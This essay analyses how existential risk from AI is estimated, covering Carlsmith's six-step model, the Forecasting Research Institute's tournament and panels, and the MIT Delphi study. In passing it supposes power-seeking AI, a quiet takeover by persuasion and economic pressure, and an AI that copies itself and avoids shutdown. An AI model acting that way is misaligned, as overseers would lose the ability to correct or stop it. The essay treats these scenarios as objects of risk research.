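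Another criticism, which Carlsmith accepts, is that requiring all six steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome. For instance, AI could seek power without meeting his definition, or someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He treats the product of his six probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. That addition covers only power-seeking AI, so it excludes disasters in which people use obedient AI to do harm.

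*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a more basic objection, that Carlsmith asks how humanity might fall into a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. In the first framing, humanity avoids catastrophe if any one step fails to happen, while in the second, which the AI safety researcher Nate Soares has argued for, several things have to go right. Someone who has no idea about any step and answers 50% to all six gets a 1.6% risk from a six-step chain to disaster, but a 98.4% risk from a six-step chain to safety.

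Logic alone does not favour either framing. Carlsmith rewrote his premises in positive terms and got about a 95% chance of avoiding the disaster, consistent with his original estimate. The choice of framing matters because people who know little tend to give middling probabilities, and multiplying these lowers the estimate for whichever outcome needs the long chain. Many who expect safety to need a long chain also believe that any one of many AI developers could cause the disaster. Those who expect disaster to need the long chain can point out that humanity has survived earlier dangers, such as the Cold War, without a complete plan.

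### Changing the structure of the model

All these calculations keep Carlsmith's chain but use different numbers. In 2023 Froolow changed the chain itself. The original gives the probability that a disaster happens but does not track whether something else happens first. Froolow's version has three possible outcomes: an AI catastrophe, an unrelated catastrophe, and a solution that makes AI completely safe. It draws dates for each stage at random from the earlier survey and records which outcome comes first.

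The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7% because about a fifth of the respondents expected a solution before a catastrophe. A model that used only the median dates would miss this. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if there was one, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution in 2060, so the solution would always arrive too late. Froolow held the probability of each step at its mean, so this result does not depend on the averaging that caused the dispute over the first essay.

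It does depend on other assumptions. Froolow treats the solution as a single event that permanently removes the danger, but acknowledges that real progress will probably come in stages. Some of the risk removed from AI also moved to other catastrophes, such as a pandemic, so total risk fell by less than AI risk. And when respondents judged how likely AI was to cause a disaster, they may already have allowed for the chance of a solution in time. If so, Froolow counts the same protection twice, as Fouchier did with his laboratory's vaccines.

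Members of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project built another version the same year in Analytica, a program for drawing and running models of cause and effect. Users can enter their own probabilities for Carlsmith's six steps or choose those of his reviewers, and can add a spread around each number. When the modellers widened the spread around Carlsmith's own figures, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. They concluded that the lower median did not mean a lower probability of catastrophe.

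They also noticed that changing the framing can reverse the illusion. In the two-step example, uncertainty lowers the median risk from 25% to 9%. If survival requires both steps instead, the same uncertainty raises the median risk from 75% to 91%. The mean risk stays at 25% in the first case and 75% in the second, so an analyst can't shift it just by being less sure.

The Analytica model also lets users give weight to broader arguments that do not follow Carlsmith's steps. For example, past predictions of doom have usually failed, and forecasts of new technology have often exaggerated its effects. On the other hand, humans displaced less intelligent species, and a more intelligent AI might displace humans. Each user chooses how much weight to give these arguments relative to the six steps, and the model displays that weight as a number that others can question. Two people who agree on every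 step can still get very different totals if they choose different weights.

When the modellers discussed the six steps at a workshop, participants found that the steps did not fit some of the scenarios they had in mind. A quiet takeover through persuasion and economic pressure might never cause $1 trillion of visible damage, so the fourth premise could be false even though humanity lost control. The third premise can be true both in a world where careful developers have built safe systems that help with defence and in one where every system is dangerous, but disaster is much more likely in the second. Anyone estimating the fourth and fifth premises has to average over such worlds mentally, and a distribution around the estimate does not show whether they did.

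## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: can track records or debate expose bias?

Carlsmith's reviewers read the same report and still disagreed widely about AI risk, and nobody could tell whose judgement was better. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out by running the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paid superforecasters, who already had good records on short-range questions, to debate existential risks with specialists. The project also included the experiment that asked the public for the risk of extinction in two number formats.

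### Four rounds of forecasting

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but her table of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters, so the two totals may be swapped. The experts included AI researchers, biologists, nuclear risk specialists and people who study existential risk in general.

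Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages in an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

1. Participants made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. Everyone could revise their answers.
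3. The organisers merged these groups into mixed teams, and participants revised again.
4. Each team read the forecasts of other teams and made its final changes.

Participants also explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than 5 million words. The organisers had spent about six months on definitions so that people who disagreed would be answering the same question. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

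The organisers rewarded accuracy on near-term questions. On questions about dates after 2030, they rewarded those who best predicted other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for good explanations, hoping that persuasive arguments would improve everyone's forecasts.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For a particular danger, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
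|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Karger points to the last row as evidence that experts do not simply exaggerate every small probability. But both groups could look up astronomers' published asteroid figures, so their agreement doesn't show how well either group judges a small probability when no such figures exist.

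People who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. These dangers have little in common technically, so a general belief about how fragile the world is may be influencing all three estimates.

The 3% is the median answer from only 29 AI experts. A 95% confidence interval for that median would run roughly from the 32nd to the 68th percentile of their answers, compared with the 47th to the 53rd in the latest AI Impacts survey.

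The disagreement does not matter for some decisions. Both medians for extinction from AI are above the 0.2% that would justify the $100 billion safety rule discussed earlier. When the organisers asked both groups how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, each group gave AI the largest share.

### Why debate changed so few minds

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. If two people trust each other and share all their evidence, their estimates should move closer together. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. It reports, in support, that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near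 future. These participants also expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were.

This pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it. Someone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and extreme long-range ones. Overestimating other people's forecasts is better evidence of a bias, because those forecasts can be checked.

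The disagreement may also have persisted for more mundane reasons. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant, whose teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and waiting more than a week for feedback. Another doubted that written comment threads were suitable for such complex questions. This kind of debate did not bring the groups together, but a better format might have done more.

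### Why nobody can score a forecast of extinction

Organisers of forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to calculate the score. If humanity survives to 2100, the scores for the two medians will be:

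- Superforecasters: (0.0038 − 0)² ≈ 0.00001
- Experts: (0.03 − 0)² = 0.0009

If humanity survives, forecasts of a 0.38% and a 3% chance of extinction will both score almost perfectly. Someone who had considered the two figures equally likely to be right should then raise the probability of the lower one only from 50% to 50.7%. Most of the participants would also not live to collect a prize. Researchers who want to reward good forecasts of extinction therefore have to base the reward on something other than whether it happens.

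### Paying people to predict one another

The tournament used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes in detail. In its basic form, organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into two separate teams and pay each team to predict the other's median answer. The organisers can score these predictions within days, even if the question is about 2100.

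The reasoning is that a forecaster who expects the other team to study the question carefully and answer honestly can best predict its answer by doing the same. Teams could cheat by agreeing to answer 1% to every question, or save effort by guessing a round number. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose ground rules to make such strategies impractical or unattractive.

This method cannot expose a bias that both teams share. Suppose the true risk is 0.1%, but everyone believes it is 5% because they have read the same influential book. A forecaster who discovers the book's mistake will still earn the most by predicting that the other team will answer 5%.

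In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted those of the experts and the superforecasters. Their reciprocal scores depended only on the predictions about others. The organisers could then ask whether people who were good at predicting others had different views of the risk. The fifth of each group with the best scores gave much lower forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100:

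| Group | Everyone | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.24% (5 people) |

The superforecasters' higher overall score at predicting other participants' answers supports their lower risk forecasts if skill at predicting people carries over to predicting events. Hadshar cites evidence that it does for short-range questions but knows of little for long-range ones. Both groups predicted the experts' answers about equally well, and the superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may be because superforecasters belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another.

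People may also assume that others think as they do. If so, anyone whose own view is close to a group's median will predict that median well without special skill, and the method will favour people with conventional opinions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves recommend treating such scores with caution, as an imperfect substitute for real results.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

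The mathematician Roger Cooke developed another approach, which gives experts who do well on test questions more influence on the final estimate. The analyst chooses questions from the experts' field whose answers are already known to the analyst or soon will be. For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and one that the answer has a 5% chance of exceeding.

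Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true answer to fall below their low value, nine between their low and middle values, nine between their middle and high values, and one above their high value. An expert's calibration score in Cooke's method is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, fit this pattern at least as badly as they did.

| | Below low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high value | Calibration score |
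|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pattern | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.0000014 |

The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are. Expert B's ranges missed 12 of the 20 answers, so B has almost no influence, regardless of fame. This weighting strongly counters the kind of overconfidence shown by the seven engineers who misjudged the embankment.

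Weighting experts by their scores on test questions works less well against other biases. An expert may be well calibrated on laboratory infections and still be wrong about human extinction, perhaps for the same reason as everyone else on the panel. The analyst also chooses the test questions, and a different set could favour different experts. If only one or two experts score well, the final estimate is largely their opinion, though it may look objective.

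### Betting on extinction

If a prediction-market contract pays $1 when an event happens and sells for 30 cents, the price suggests a probability of about 30%. But nobody could collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct, so a selfish trader would pay nothing for such a contract even if extinction were likely. The price would be close to zero and might reassure people for no good reason.

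Betting on survival has a different problem, because traders discount a payout that is decades away. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of 2100 if humanity still exists, and the market pays no interest. A trader who can earn 3% a year elsewhere would pay only about 11 cents for it today, even if extinction were impossible. Someone who read that price as the probability of survival would infer an 89% chance of extinction.

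Some forecasting websites, such as Metaculus, award points instead of money. Hadshar quotes a Metaculus forecast of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100. Forecasters who play for points don't give up interest on their money, but those who answer 0% can never lose points for it, because nobody would be left to score the forecast after extinction. Markets and websites can work well for early warning signs such as a new AI ability, but someone then has to judge what each sign implies about extinction. Market prices also give more influence to people who bet more, and they don't show what evidence those people had.

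### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that chance could explain. Educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

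Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability they gave to the actual outcomes on three tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
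| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The four results are weak evidence that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and any one of them alone favours the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

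Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. In these examples, experts expected more technological change than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

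Different expectations about the speed of AI progress also explain only part of the disagreement about extinction. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world as much, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The follow-up question was not limited to extinction caused by AI, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, even if superforecasters were certain that such AI would arrive by 2070, they would apparently remain much less worried than the experts.

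Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and another that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median still did not beat the trend rule, though weak evidence suggests it beat the no-change rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A person who habitually expects little to happen can therefore build a good record, and the same habit would lead to a low forecast of extinction whether or not that forecast was right.

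The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose views on extinction to trust. But the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Cooke's method would therefore probably have made little difference here, because giving more weight to accurate forecasters changes an estimate only if their beliefs differ from those of the rest.

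This does not show that skill is irrelevant. With only 38 questions, luck has a large effect on anyone's score. If luck explained 70% of the differences in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as only about 0.16, and among 169 people chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. The result therefore rules out a strong link but not a modest one. It also covers only forecasts for the next three years, and skill at forecasting decades ahead may be different.

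### Who took part and who left

The two groups differed in their ties to the effective altruism movement as well as in expertise. Members of this movement try to find the most effective ways to do good, and many of them consider AI an especially serious danger. According to figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's main report, quoted by readers in the comments on its announcement, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The organisers also advertised on the movement's online forum, where their post, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked interested people to answer questions about their views on existential risk.

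About 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world are unusually open to unorthodox ideas, and so more likely to accept arguments for high risk. Superforecasters already took part in tournaments as a hobby, so joining this one was less unusual for them. Nobody measured the participants' personalities, and the drop-out rates alone do not show whether the experts who left were less worried than those who stayed.

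Ties to effective altruism do not explain all the differences. Toby Ord, a philosopher closely associated with the movement, put the risk of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century. The nuclear experts' median was higher, at 0.55%, even though it covered only extinction, which is one kind of existential catastrophe. If the experts had adopted the movement's views, their figure should have been lower. The 42% also covers experts in every subject, so we cannot tell from it how many of the 29 AI experts had such ties.

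Superforecasters may also be biased. They earned their reputations mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. Karger says that most evidence about good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, far above 0.38%.

### A search for questions that would change minds

Some critics thought the tournament's participants had not debated AI in enough depth, or had not heard its dangers explained by the right people. The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI did this in April and May 2023.

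Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended or approved the concerned participants, who included AI safety researchers. The organisers chose people for their opposing views, so the gap between the two groups does not measure how much experts and forecasters disagree in general.

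Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
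| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six gave a reason outside the debate, namely that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. So the five-point fall overstates how much the sceptics persuaded them.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement.

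The researchers found moderate evidence against **misunderstanding** as a cause of the disagreement. Participants held regular video calls, and each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had missed one of the concerned group's main points, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' leading argument was that many things have to go wrong for humanity to die out. The same dispute over framing arose about Carlsmith's six steps, so the two sides may have understood each other less well than their summaries suggest.

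Participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most would have answers by 2030. The organisers chose 33 of them for a ten-minute forecast and four for about an hour's work each. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and what the overall risk would be if it happened.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of opponents, the expected gap between their estimates fell from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a drop of only about 5%. The sceptics thought this finding had about a 1% chance, though it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%.

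The mathematics makes a large expected change difficult. As explained earlier, a person's possible future estimates must average out to the present one, so a sceptic at 0.1% can give at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 1%. The same rule limits how much any question can bring two people together. Suppose they have these views:

| | Risk now | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not |
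|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned participant | 25% | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 0.09% |

The gap is now 24.9 points, and it would grow to 34 with the finding or shrink to 14.9 without it. If the finding has a 50% chance, the average future gap is 24.5 points, about the same as now. If it has a 1% chance, the average falls to 15.1, mainly because the concerned participant will probably become less worried. If two people agree on how likely a result is, they can't expect it to narrow their gap on average, unless it might reverse which of them is more worried. The small effect of the best cruxes therefore doesn't mean that the participants were stubborn.

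Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that any single crux could explain about 5% to 10% of the disagreement. They did not ask participants about several surprising things happening together, which could have a much larger effect. The best questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment research, while the best for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power harmfully. Economic effects and progress in many AI abilities, two common topics in public debate, would change few minds. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their views. That may be sensible if those peers are well informed, but it could also preserve a bias the whole group shares.

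The organisers found substantial evidence that different expectations for the distant future helped explain the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or greatly reduce human wellbeing within the next thousand years.

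These long-range figures make the groups look closer on extinction than they are, because they include much milder outcomes. The organisers also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people in remote places would survive.

Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and started from cases in which a more intelligent species arrived and others died out, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this difference may not reflect a general habit of mind, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory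 to explain it. The study covered only AI, so it cannot show whether the same people would reason differently about other subjects.

Disagreement also persists outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34% of responses reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. The institute has also looked for useful questions by asking experts to build simple networks of questions about AI risk (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*).

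### What the 2030 questions can settle

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. They cover global temperatures, clean energy, US spending on computer research and development, employment, and the use of nuclear weapons. The institute can then compare forecasters' accuracy over about three years with their accuracy over about eight, and check whether people who do well over the longer period have different views on extinction.

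One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters' by only 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought a yes unlikely. Humanity's survival until then would be even weaker evidence, since the median forecasts of extinction from AI by 2030 were 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among experts.

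Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions also resolve in 2030, and they allow a more direct test for bias. Participants recorded how particular results would change their estimates, so the organisers can ask for new estimates and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. A mismatch would not prove bias, because other events in the meantime could also have affected the estimates, but the participant would have to explain it.

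## Two expert panels on AI catastrophe in 2026

Two expert panels with results published in mid-2026 gave very different estimates of the danger from AI up to 2030. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), experts gave each of 18 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The median expert on the other panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3%. Much of the gap comes from the studies' very different thresholds for a catastrophe.

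### Three rounds of anonymous answers

The first study came from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi technique of repeated anonymous surveys, which worked as follows:

1. The researchers invited people they had identified, asked participants to nominate colleagues, and let others nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. In all, 272 experts from 37 countries took part.
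2. In September 2025 the experts saw a list of 24 risks and rated those they knew about. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.
3. In October they saw charts of the first answers and other people's anonymous comments, and could revise their own.
4. In November they did the same with the October results. The forms already contained their earlier answers, so anyone who changed nothing kept the same estimate.

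The researchers asked experts how likely each of five levels of harm was over the next five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were. The experts answered by dividing 100 points among the levels.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
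| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion |

The full scale covers eight other kinds of harm, including damage to democracy, privacy and the environment. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*, experts who expected several kinds of harm had to use the highest level that applied.

Dividing points lets an expert show uncertainty about how bad the harm will be, but not how confident they are in the probabilities themselves. Someone who puts 20 points on "catastrophic" may have strong evidence for 20%, or may have been almost as willing to write 2%.

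The researchers also turned each set of answers into a severity score. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, this is the average level, counting negligible as 1 and catastrophic as 5. The score loses a lot of information. A risk that is certain to cause "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The first would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second could kill more than a million people. The five risks with the highest scores show the same problem:

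| Risk | Severity score | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Experts also gave estimates for a future with "pragmatic" and cost-effective safety measures. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and all 24 risks stayed at 5% or higher. The researchers described these measures only briefly, so some experts may have imagined much stronger measures than others.

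### Why the 18 risks cannot be added up

Eighteen risks of 10% each add up to 180%, which cannot be a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but they are not independent. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the attack could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". A race between developers could make both more likely.

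If the same catastrophe accounted for every category, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%, the figure for the most likely category. If the categories never overlapped, it could be close to 100%. The study cannot narrow this range because the researchers did not ask the experts about the risks together. The researchers warned against combining the figures, both in the paper and in a press release from MIT Sloan (2026).

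The 10% mark also has no special meaning. Saeri and colleagues describe it as a reference level for comparing the risks, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it.

### The second panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the 2022 tournament, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people repeatedly. At the start, the panel included 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and also included superforecasters and members of the public.

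In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of all people within five years. The median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

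In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave much lower estimates than experts for extinction from AI, but here they gave a slightly higher estimate than experts for the smaller disaster. This suggests that their low extinction estimates reflect doubt that a serious accident would lead to mass death, and not simply low expectations of AI.

### What an estimate depends on

The institute also asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's estimates for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people:

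| AI progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Conditional forecasts like these show which beliefs an overall estimate depends on. A person's overall estimate should equal the average of their estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each one is. *Introducing LEAP*, which presents the panel's early results, reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. The rapid scenario's contribution to the risk by 2030 would then be:

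23% × 1% = 0.23%

The rapid-progress scenario therefore accounts for about three quarters of the overall 0.3%, although it has less than a one in four chance of happening. This calculation is rough because it mixes averages from an earlier survey with medians from Wave 9. A reader who has since become sure that progress will be rapid can update the estimate from 0.3% to 1%.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), a critic disputed the scenario weights. The critic pointed out that the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, rather than how likely each scenario was. An expert who was certain that ambiguous evidence would split the panel could answer 23% for rapid progress without believing it had a 23% chance of happening. The critic also thought that the slow scenario described something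 close to human-level AI. If so, people who expect less progress than that have no scenario to choose, and their estimate of the risk could be lower than the "slow" figures.

The gap between the scenarios does not show how much slowing AI down would reduce the risk, because worlds with rapid progress may also have weaker laws or more hostile relations between countries, and some of the extra risk could come from those differences. The institute says only that the scenarios partly identify the risk from faster progress.

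Wave 9 also asked about catastrophes from any cause. The institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent before taking the median, which avoids combining separate medians. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. Some experts gave AI a high share because they expected it to play a part in almost any disaster, while others counted the main non-AI dangers separately. Part of their disagreement may therefore be about what counts as an AI catastrophe.

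### How much the thresholds explain

The studies used three different thresholds:

| | MIT Delphi study | LEAP catastrophe | LEAP major harm event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | More than 1 million | More than 10% of people, about 800 million | At least 50 |
| Other ways to qualify | More than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm of other kinds | None | $100 billion in damage |
| What counts | Harm from one kind of AI risk over five years | Deaths within five years | One event |
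| Estimate for about 2030 | 21.5% for the highest risk (mean) | 0.3% (median) | See below |

The two LEAP questions give the best measure of the threshold's effect because the same panel answered both in the same survey. For 2050, lowering the threshold raised the median from 2% to 62%, a 31-fold increase.

A comparison with the Delphi study needs an estimate for an earlier date. LEAP experts gave a one in four chance that the major harm event would come by 2031, apparently on the assumption that it happens at all. Combining this with the 62% gives:

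62% × 25% = 15.5%

This is only a rough guide because medians do not strictly multiply. If the one in four chance did not depend on the event happening, the estimate would be 25%.

The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 72 times LEAP's 0.3%. Using the lower LEAP threshold raises LEAP's figure by a factor of about 52, so the Delphi figure is then only 1.4 times as high. On the 25% reading, the change in threshold accounts for more than the whole gap.

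This makes the panels look closer than they are. The LEAP estimate of 15.5% covers every kind of AI event, while the Delphi estimate of 21.5% covers only one category. An accident that killed 60 people would meet the LEAP threshold but would only be "substantial" on the Delphi scale. If both panels had thought only about deaths, the Delphi estimate should have been much lower than the LEAP one.

The thresholds also affect what the Delphi figures mean for policy. Neil Thompson, director of MIT FutureTech, said in the MIT Sloan release that people would consider risks of this size intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That comparison is misleading if much of the 21.5% comes from financial losses, because safety limits in those industries mainly concern accidents that kill people.

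### What could explain the remainder

The Delphi scale counts a total surveillance state or the global collapse of democracy as catastrophic, even if nobody dies. Neither would meet the LEAP threshold unless it also caused enough deaths or damage.

LEAP asked about one event, but some Delphi experts added up losses over several years or across many people. One pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year of work, their combined loss would reach the catastrophic level even in a future that was good overall.

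LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show how much this matters. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects losses reported to the FBI to rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Straight lines between those years give a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AI caused 60% of that, its share would pass $100 billion without any single disaster. Most Delphi experts probably did not add up losses this way, or their averages would have been much higher. But if one in ten did and answered 100%, those answers alone would contribute ten percentage points to the average.

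**Means and medians.** The Delphi figures are means, while the LEAP figures are medians. The Delphi mean of 21.5% has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. About 120 experts rated this risk, so the interval implies that their answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Since no answer can be below zero, many must have been low and some very high, and the median was probably well below 21.5%. In the last two AI Impacts surveys, the mean was 3.2 and 1.8 times the median. The same ratios would put the Delphi median between about 7% and 12%.

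**The answer format.** Unsure experts may have drifted towards an even split of 20 points per level, as unsure respondents may have done on the five-outcome question in the AI Impacts survey. If a quarter of the experts gave each level 20 points and the rest put 5% on catastrophe, the mean for catastrophe would be 8.75%. Even splits cannot explain all the answers, because they would give a severity score of 3 and the highest-rated risks scored almost 3.5.

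The Delphi participants specialise in AI risks and rated only the risks they knew about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such specialists may be unusually worried about their own subjects and less well calibrated than forecasters.

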